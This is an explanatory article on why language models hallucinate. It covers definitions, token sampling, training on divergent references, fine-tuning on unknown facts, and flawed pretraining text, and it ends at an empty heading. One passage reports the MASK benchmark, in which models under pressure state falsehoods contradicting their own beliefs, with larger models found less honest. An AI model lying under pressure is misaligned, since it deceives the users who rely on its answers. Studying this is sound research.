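# Hallucination in generative AI: why models give plausible but wrong answers, and what this does to policy advice and trust

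## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that is fluent and plausible but false, or that is not supported by the material it should be based on. The term is used mostly for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text in response to a typed request (the prompt). A hallucinated answer might give the wrong date for a law, include an invented figure in a summary, or cite a study that does not exist.

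*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a typical example. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek's R1 gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard, and Llama 4 Scout gave a third and placed it at MIT. Each title was plausible, because Kalai is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, but all three were wrong, as were the years the models gave.

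### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a comma. From the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Chatbots can choose at random among the likelier tokens instead of always picking the most probable one, because this comes closer to the variety of human writing, as Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. A setting called "temperature" controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens, and Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, describes it as a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

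The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of trillions of tokens, gathered automatically from the web. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that much of this text is fabricated, outdated or biased. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true, so a false sentence affects the parameters in the same way as a true one.

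A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it further on example answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and on automatic rewards, for example when a program confirms that a sum is correct. Accuracy is one aim of this training, and several of the methods reduce hallucination. The finished assistant still writes every answer one token at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution.

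Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in". It gives the correct year, 2019, a probability of 0.5, 2018 and 2020 0.2 each, and 2021 0.1. (These probabilities are invented.) All four years make a grammatical sentence that reads like a news agency report. "Banana" has a probability near zero because sentences in the training text do not continue that way. The model is therefore about as fluent here as it could be, but half of the sentences it produces are false.

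Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The chance of 2019 rises to about 0.74, so roughly one sentence in four is false. At a temperature near zero, the model produces 2019 every time. But if its probabilities had favoured 2020, it would have produced that false year every time. The English would have been just as good, because the model learns grammar from patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but learns the year from the few that mention this vaccine.

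### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation adopted the term "hallucination" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their models worked from a source, either a text to translate or an article to shorten. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives as the standard definition content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Faithfulness means agreement with the source, even if the source is false, while factuality means agreement with the world.

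Errors can also be classified by how an output departs from its source, a distinction that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied to summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In Ji and colleagues' version, an intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The four candidate summaries below are of this short source, adapted from one of their examples: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. Approval followed successful clinical trials."

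| Candidate summary | Against the source | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Agrees | True |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | Contradicts it (intrinsic) | False |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, made by Merck, in 2019. | Goes beyond it (extrinsic) | True |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, made by Pfizer, in 2019. | Goes beyond it (extrinsic) | False |

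Anyone with the source can see at once that 2021 is wrong, but can't tell from it whether Merck or Pfizer made the vaccine. Merck did, so adding its name is arguably useful. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true, as when a summary correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election that the article had not dated. Yet when they had people check machine summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. Those summarisers are long obsolete, so the figure can't be applied to the models of 2026, but readers still can't tell from the source alone whether an addition is true.

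The source also dates the "initial outbreak" of Ebola to 2014, but the disease first appeared in 1976. A summary that repeats this mistake is faithful to the source but false, so comparing the two texts won't reveal it.

Most people now ask chatbots questions without attaching a document, and "hallucination" has come to mean any false statement, not only one that a source document doesn't support. The two meanings can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage stating Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher on general question answering would not, because it is true.

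Liu's group proposes fixing the "reference world" in advance, together with a rule for which evidence takes precedence when two pieces conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into single claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false, but not if claims are merely unknown. If the source is the whole reference world, neither the Merck nor the Pfizer summary is a hallucination under this test, although Ji and colleagues would classify both as extrinsic hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Liu's group, count every unverifiable statement as a hallucination. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the evaluator used.

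Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, say that "I'm not sure, but perhaps 2020" is not a hallucination, because the reader can see that the answer may be wrong. They audited papers on hallucination from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

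### Lies, stale facts and bad sums

Lying requires a mismatch between what a speaker believes and what they say. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for this mismatch. It first raises a factual matter in a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. It then asks about the same matter several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's "belief", without settling whether a model believes anything in the human sense. If the answer under pressure contradicts this belief, the benchmark scores it as a lie. A false belief repeated in good faith is an inaccuracy, and hallucinations belong in that category. Among the 27 models tested, all since superseded, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which suggests that accuracy and honesty are separate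 properties. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also distinguishes lying from hallucination, and ties lying to an incentive to give false information.

Outdated knowledge is a different kind of failure. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, though Paris held the Games in 2024. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count this as hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data, though an official who quotes it is still wrong. The paper does count a description of the "unique collections" at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The distinction is practical, because newer documents correct the outdated answer, whereas a model asked about the bookshop should decline to answer. *HalluLens* also redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so the term now has two senses in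 the literature.

An ordinary reasoning mistake starts from the right facts but makes an error in the steps. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an invented company reports revenue of $2.1 billion against expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary that put the shortfall at $300 million would contain a subtraction error, which anyone with the two figures could correct. A summary saying the company beat expectations, their example of a hallucination, misreports the facts themselves. The distinction is not always clear, though. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates systematic reasoning failures from the errors it targets, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat a miscount of the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt.

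### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus. Ji and colleagues think the term fits generated text because hallucinated text also seems real at first glance. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false or meaning to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that models resemble confabulating patients only in behaviour, because a model has no episodic memory that could have gaps.

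Researchers define confabulation in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model given identical instructions names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. They would call the incorrect sotorasib answer a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that the model avoids under some other wording or setting.

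The other candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, argues that the label fits even when a chatbot's text is true, because the chatbot's task is to produce convincing humanlike text. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that this argument has implausible implications and that the rhetoric harms education by working against sensible teaching about these tools. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three metaphors and ask what anyone would lose by dropping them. We would probably lose little, since "factual mistake" would do in most sentences. But "hallucination" is now established, and Kim and colleagues keep it as the umbrella term despite their complaints about its use.

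### Why a plausible error costs more

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that early language models often produced nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. When a current model states a wrong answer confidently, the reader has no cue to check it. According to Zhang and colleagues, current models write well enough that even specialists in medicine and law find some of the errors hard to detect.

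A briefing might have forty citations, one of them to a paper that does not exist. If that citation is garbled, a reader will strike it out in seconds. If it looks like the others, the reader has to take the risk or look up all forty, which may use up whatever time the model saved. The amount of harm depends on the reader as well as on the text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticises the usual classifications on this point, because they give the same label to an error that a user notices and discounts and to one that the user acts on.

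Policy work puts more people between the error and the decision. An analyst asks a model for evidence on rent subsidies and gets a paragraph with a figure and a citation. The analyst adds the paragraph to a draft and smooths the wording. The adviser who receives the draft sees a colleague's work, with nothing to show which sentences came from a machine, and cuts it to a page. The minister decides after reading that page, which may well have kept the figure and dropped the citation. The International Monetary Fund described the problem of plausible wrong answers in 2023, but even a minister who understood it well would find nothing on the page to prompt a question.

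## When training examples say more than their sources

A model may put an unsupported figure in a briefing because it learned from examples in which people wrote more than their material supported. Researchers first studied this in programs that turn a source into text, such as an article into a summary or a table of statistics into a match report. To train such a program, a developer needs thousands of pairs, each containing a source and a reference, which is the human-written text that the program should learn to produce from that source. The reference often contains statements that the source does not support. This mismatch is called source-reference divergence, and Ji and colleagues describe it as the main way training data cause hallucination.

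### Where the pairs come from

Paying people to write hundreds of thousands of descriptions is expensive, so developers often take existing text and match it to sources using a rough rule. WikiBio, a dataset for generating short biographies, has 728,321 such pairs, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). In each pair, the source is a Wikipedia infobox (the panel of facts beside an article) and the reference is the article's first sentence. Wikipedia's editors wrote that sentence to introduce a person and had no reason to limit it to facts in the infobox.

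The infobox for the musician Michael Dahlquist gives his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument. The first sentence of the article adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. This is true, but no program could work it out from the infobox. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62% of the references in a sample of WikiBio pairs contained extra information of this kind, based on the judgments of three crowd workers per pair. The figure is approximate because the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer from a table.

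Stricter matching rules have the same weakness. For *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected Wikipedia sentences that shared a number with at least three non-zero digits with a table on the same page, matched three cells in one row, or were connected by hyperlink to a table elsewhere. A sentence that passes such a test is probably about the same subject as the table, but it can still include details that the table doesn't contain.

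Some training examples would diverge from their sources even if the two were perfectly matched. People offer opinions and anecdotes in conversation, and it would be tiresome to talk to someone who only recited a fact sheet. Ji and colleagues call this kind of divergence innate, and note that designers of chat systems tolerate it because it makes replies more engaging.

### How training reproduces the extra facts

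Training lowers the −log *p* penalty from the previous section. Suppose a developer trains a model on biographies, and some of the source tables have no birthplace. In 40% of those cases the reference gives a birthplace anyway, because the editor knew it, and nothing in the tables distinguishes these cases from the others. (The numbers are invented.) Let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to adding a birthplace when the table has none. The average penalty for this choice is

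*L*(*q*) = −0.4 ln *q* − 0.6 ln(1 − *q*).

A model that stated only what was in its tables would have a *q* near zero. At *q* = 0.01 the average penalty is 1.85, because each reference with a birthplace has a penalty of 4.6. The average is 0.98 at *q* = 0.1, 0.67 at *q* = 0.4, and 1.42 at *q* = 0.9. It is lowest at *q* = 0.4, where the derivative, −0.4/*q* + 0.6/(1 − *q*), equals zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards supplying a birthplace in 40% of the cases where it has no information about one.

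The same calculation applies to the choice of place. Suppose the rest of the table leaves five towns equally likely. The penalty is lowest when the model gives each town a probability of 20%, so it will name the right one about one time in five. Of 100 new people whose tables lack a birthplace, the model will add one for 40, and about 32 of those will be wrong. This can happen even if every birthplace in the training references was true, because the model learns to add birthplaces as the editors did but lacks the knowledge they drew on.

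### What the early studies measured

The models in these studies are long obsolete, though their figures for the human-written references still describe the datasets.

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, built a dataset called RotoWire that pairs about 4,900 professional reports on basketball games with an average of 628 statistical records per game. They trained a program to extract claims such as "Miami Heat, 95 points" from a text and compared each claim with the records. In the human reports, 92% of the extracted claims matched. A simple template with blanks for the names and numbers reached 99%, while the neural models reached 47% to 71%. One generated report also described a team winning "in front of their home crowd", a stock phrase that nothing in the statistics supported. Divergence explains the stock phrase well, since sports writers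 often use such phrases, but it explains the wrong scores poorly, because the human reports mostly got the scores right.

Maynez and colleagues took the 500 BBC articles for their check of machine summaries from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 articles. Each reference summary in XSum is the sentence the journalist wrote to introduce the article. The same annotators also checked these sentences, and in 76.9% of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported or contradicted by the article. The rates for the four models ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, so the models departed from their sources about as often as the journalists had. As in the birthplace example, the models' additions were nearly all false, whereas Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' sentences were true.

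The match is weaker for contradictions. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences contained a word that misrepresented something in the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the machine summaries. The models could hardly have learned all of those errors from the references.

The type of reference summary also seems to matter. In *FEQA* (2020), two models trained on XSum made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Models trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which stay close to the wording of the articles, made far fewer. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference type, because a model that mostly copies has fewer chances to make errors.

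*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three datasets in which people chat with a relevant passage in front of them. Two linguists judged 200 human responses from each dataset and 200 responses from each of three models the researchers had trained on that dataset. The table gives the share of responses that were wholly or partly unsupported by the passage.

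| Who or what wrote the responses | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (the references) | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

More than half of the hallucinations in each dataset were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, so the human rates are less alarming than they look. "I love that film" counts as a hallucination under this scheme, though it would mislead nobody. But a larger check of Wizard of Wikipedia, in which crowd workers labelled 4,000 responses, found a still higher rate of 74.4%.

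The rise from 62.0% to 81.2% for GPT-2 needs another explanation, since a model that matched its training data would stay at 62%. Dziri and colleagues suggest several but test none of them. One is that the model continues human text during training but its own text in use, so early errors lead to later ones. Another is the way the software picks tokens, which in this study was to keep only the most likely ones, enough to make up 60% of the probability. Suppose the model had two options, an unsupported remark at 0.62 and a supported one at 0.38. The software would discard the supported remark, and the unsupported one would appear every time. By the same arithmetic, the 40% birthplace habit would disappear. Real choices involve thousands of tokens, so this can be only part of the explanation, but the example shows how token selection can exaggerate whatever most references do.

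### What the remedies gained

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the reference texts. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues had annotators highlight the table cells that supported a sentence, delete every unsupported phrase, replace pronouns with names, and correct the grammar. A sentence about the German sprinter Gabriele Becker originally included a national under-23 title that was not in the table. The revised version stated only that she competed at the 1995 World Championships, individually and in the relay. In about 30% of the candidate pairs, the table supported no part of the sentence. Deletion cut the average length of the remaining sentences from 26.6 tokens to 15.9, so about two fifths of the text had no support in the tables.

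After the cleaning, evaluators judged 93.6% of the references to be faithful, but the two best models trained on them were faithful in only 73.6% and 76.2% of their outputs. Given a table in which Western Province lost the 1939 Currie Cup match 17–6, one model wrote that Western Province had won it, and that this was the first Currie Cup. The experiment doesn't show how much the cleaning helped, because it didn't compare these models with models trained on the original sentences.

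Filtering takes less work, since a program scores each pair for unsupported content and the developer drops the worst ones. Ji and colleagues consider filtering suitable when the noise is low or moderate, but dropping whole pairs also throws away good text, because a reference is usually only partly unsupported. Removing every divergent pair from WikiBio would leave only 38% of it. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a worse case, in summaries of hospital stays. Fewer than 2,000 of the references contained only names and terms found in the patient's notes, and no obvious threshold separated good references from bad, so the researchers revised the references sentence by sentence instead. For tables, developers can also extract the facts from the reference and correct the source to match.

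Other researchers changed the model instead of the data. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, added a confidence score meant to make the model draw on the table whenever it writes a content phrase, and human evaluators found its WikiBio biographies more faithful than those of earlier systems. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) proposes further training with rewards to limit the effect of divergent examples. CTRL, the best performer in the dialogue study, used markers that steer the model towards objective, supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia it cut the rate of unsupported replies to 36.0%, but 42.0% of its replies were "uncooperative", compared with 8.5% of human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large parts of the passage with little regard for what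 the other speaker had just said.

Divergence also distorts evaluation. The usual automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with the reference. If the reference includes a band that isn't in the table, an output that invents a band can score well because its wording is similar. Dhingra and colleagues showed this with three versions of the Dahlquist biography, comparing BLEU with their own measure, PARENT.

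| How the generated sentence describes him | True? | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the Californian band Grateful Dead | No | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | Yes | 0.73 | 0.84 |

PARENT gives credit for a phrase if it occurs in the reference or the table supports it. When measuring omissions, it largely ignores the parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. Across two sets of WikiBio systems, its average correlation with human preferences was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and roughly zero for ROUGE. But for single pairs of texts, it matched human preferences only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

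A measure that checks output against the source can also be used to select output. Maynez and colleagues took summaries of each article from four models and picked the one that a program rated most likely to follow from the article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%. The gain could only be small because often none of the four summaries was faithful.

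### General models and facts they do not know

Fine-tuning a current model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of source-reference pairs, can still involve divergence, where the reference contains information missing from the source. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this extremely common in datasets for describing structured data, and gives the example of a restaurant whose reference calls it "reasonably priced" although the source lists no such fact. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives a similar example and considers the problem hard to eliminate, since sources tend to be compact and specific while references are more general.

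The account does not transfer so easily to pretraining, where a document comes without a source. The nearest equivalent is the text so far. A web page about a computer scientist may give the title of a dissertation that nothing earlier on the page implies, and the penalty is lower for a model that expects some plausible title at that point. By the reasoning of the birthplace example, the model will then supply a title whether or not it has stored the right one. This is an extension of the argument, and none of the early studies tested it. (False statements and gaps in the pretraining text are a separate problem.)

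Post-training offers a closer parallel. People or other models write the example answers, which may contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. What the model learned in pretraining takes the place of the source, and an answer that goes beyond it resembles a divergent reference. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training on such answers does harm.

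The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a now obsolete Google model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To test the model's knowledge, they put each question to it in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions.

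The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done almost no harm by then, but they did with longer training. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on facts the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

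A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned),

where both quantities are shares of the whole training set and accuracy is in percentage points. Once the model has learned everything in the set, replacing a tenth of the known examples with unknown ones costs about 1.6 points. The harm also spread to other types of question, so that training on the locations of unfamiliar places could worsen answers about who founded a company.

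Gekhman and colleagues tried three remedies that resemble the earlier ones. Two of them, stopping the training early and removing the unknown examples, avoided most of the damage. The third was to replace the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". When half the training examples were unknown, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary version at its best point. Training only on the facts that the model already answered most reliably gave lower overall accuracy than training on facts it answered less reliably (40.5% against 43.6%).

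That study used one model and very short answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found the same pattern (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

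They also found a way to add new facts with little loss. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with an extra penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the loss to about 2 points, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more realistic collection of instructions and answers, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the quality of the answers. These results don't show how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026, which are far bigger and go through much longer post-training.

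### Habit or interference?

The damage has two competing explanations. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model probably learns to answer without regard to the facts it has stored, which is the divergence account in a new setting. Kaplan and colleagues proposed that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored.

To separate the two explanations, researchers taught models invented facts about invented places, some with names that sound like cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but the codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model were merely learning to state things it had no basis for, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

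This is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting. It does not rule out the habit of answering without knowing, because that habit would show up mainly on questions the model could never answer, and the experiment counts only wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The "I don't know" experiment does bear on questions the model could never answer, and there the model's behaviour followed its examples. Gekhman and colleagues also cite work by Kang and others in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in their training data. Interference probably explains errors on facts the model used to know, while imitation probably explains errors on facts it never knew.

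Neither explains why a model fails to use facts it still has. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. In one test, the model had to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description in which only one fact told them apart. Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

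A second test used everyday problems in which an obvious association suggests the wrong answer. In one problem of this type, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too. On 500 such questions, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

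Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are very frequent in pretraining text and outweigh the details of the prompt. Their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so the test results are stronger evidence than the theorem. In the car wash case, the prompt contains all the information needed for a correct answer, and the advice to walk short distances is sound in the texts it came from.

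## Errors, gaps and machine-written text in training data

The models made the car wash mistake by misapplying sound text, but mistakes can also come from flaws in the text itself. A pretraining collection includes false statements, outdated statements and text that earlier models wrote. It also contains very little about many of the facts that a specialist needs. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2007. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), it became one of the most important sources of training text for generative AI after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020.

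### False statements

The birthplace calculation applies to false statements too. If a share *r* of the pages that mention a fact give the same false version of it, training pushes the model towards giving that version a probability of *r*. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that controls this share. The researchers take a pretrained model and continue its training on text about a fixed list of facts, each with a true version and a plausible false one. They set the false share at levels such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%, and measure which version the model is more likely to give. If this text were the model's only source on the facts, it should favour the true version at 10%, neither version at 50% and the false version at 90%, but its pretraining also affects the result.

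False statements on the web often disagree with one another, which limits their effect on a model's answers. Suppose 100 pages give the year of a law. Forty correctly give 2019, and the other sixty are spread evenly over twelve wrong years. A model trained on these pages will assign 2019 a probability of 0.40 and each wrong year 0.05. At a temperature near zero, it will answer correctly every time, although most of the pages were wrong. If all sixty had copied the same wrong year, the model would always give that year instead.

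Experiments on small models show a similar divide between varied and consistent errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model with 86 million parameters, trained on contradictory text, gave the correct completion 59.0% of the probability when the comparison covered every error the test could generate. The preference looked stronger, at 77.6%, when the comparison used one sampled error at a time. But when the false statements followed a single coherent rule, the models did not filter them out in any of the main conditions. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, making varied errors predictable also removed the correct answer's small advantage. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, but the results suggest that one popular myth, repeated consistently, does more harm than many unrelated mistakes.

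A model can also predict text slightly better by picking up signs that a document is unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled every event. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, twice the rate expected by chance, so one false event raises the probability that another is false from about 2% to about 4%. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are only a rough measure of misinformation.

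Wrong claims in respectable journals are harder to discount because they look the same as correct ones. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) compares how often a field's literature presents a hypothesis as successful with how often the result replicates. In one large project, about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated. Assuming the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 56 percentage points, which Chauhan offers only as an order of magnitude. For example, many early studies supported ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, but a large later replication found little support for the effect. A model trained mostly on the early papers would describe the theory as well established.

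Adding true text later may repair only part of the damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false documents and then on truthful corrections, and compared them with control models given matching truthful documents from the start. In some cases the corrected model again preferred the right answer but still did worse on decisions that depended on it, while the control model made competent decisions after the same correction. Testing the corrected model only by asking for the fact would have missed this problem.

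### Facts that change

The Olympics example involved an event after the training text ended, but a model can also be out of date about earlier changes. Suppose a minister leaves office after ten years, one month before the training text ends. If the press writes about the office at a steady rate, the text has 120 months of articles that name the old minister and one month that names the new one. Unless the model makes good use of the articles' dates, it gets the lowest penalty by predicting the old name.

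Retractions cause the same problem in science. Chauhan notes that retracted papers are often still cited positively, and that the Retraction Watch database has well over 50,000 entries. If a crawler saved a paper before it was retracted, that copy carries no warning, and the retraction notice is a separate, much shorter document.

Live search can supply newer information, but only if the chatbot uses it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"*, describe an audit in which every chatbot had web search built in. The researchers did not change the search setting, because they assumed most users wouldn't, so the software determined whether to search. A user may therefore get an answer from old training text without realising that the chatbot did not search.

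### Facts that few pages mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the amount of relevant training text. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to identify the people, places and things in each document. For each test question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

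BLOOM-176B, an open model that is now obsolete, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data held about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000. These counts include many documents that don't give the answer. In a manual check of 300 documents counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten such documents may include only about three that state the fact.

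Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. The comparison is imperfect because the people had the relevant text in front of them. Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence by deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions and retraining a model of 4.8 billion parameters from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had also done badly on them.

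The researchers extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well from memory. Results on newer models suggest that storage is no longer the main obstacle, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the rest. They then asked about the fact without that text, in two directions and with two phrasings for each. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model got all four questions right in more than half of its gradable answers.

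Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could generate intermediate text before answering, which developers call thinking, that share fell to 11% or 12%. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-read pages | Most-read pages |
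|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Rarity therefore still matters, but mostly because it makes a stored fact harder for a model to recall. This fits the earlier result where models chose the wrong scientist even though they could state the relevant facts when asked separately. The "known" standard is strict, so the failure rates overstate the risk for any single question. Without a thinking step, for example, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form.

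These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better. The choice of Wikipedia is a bigger limitation for policy work, where a figure such as a vacancy rate from a regional housing survey may appear in only one PDF. Facts that occur only once in the training text raise a separate statistical problem. Coverage is also uneven between cultures. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, mention models that responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli and whiskey instead of more appropriate food and drink.

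### The case of bixonimania

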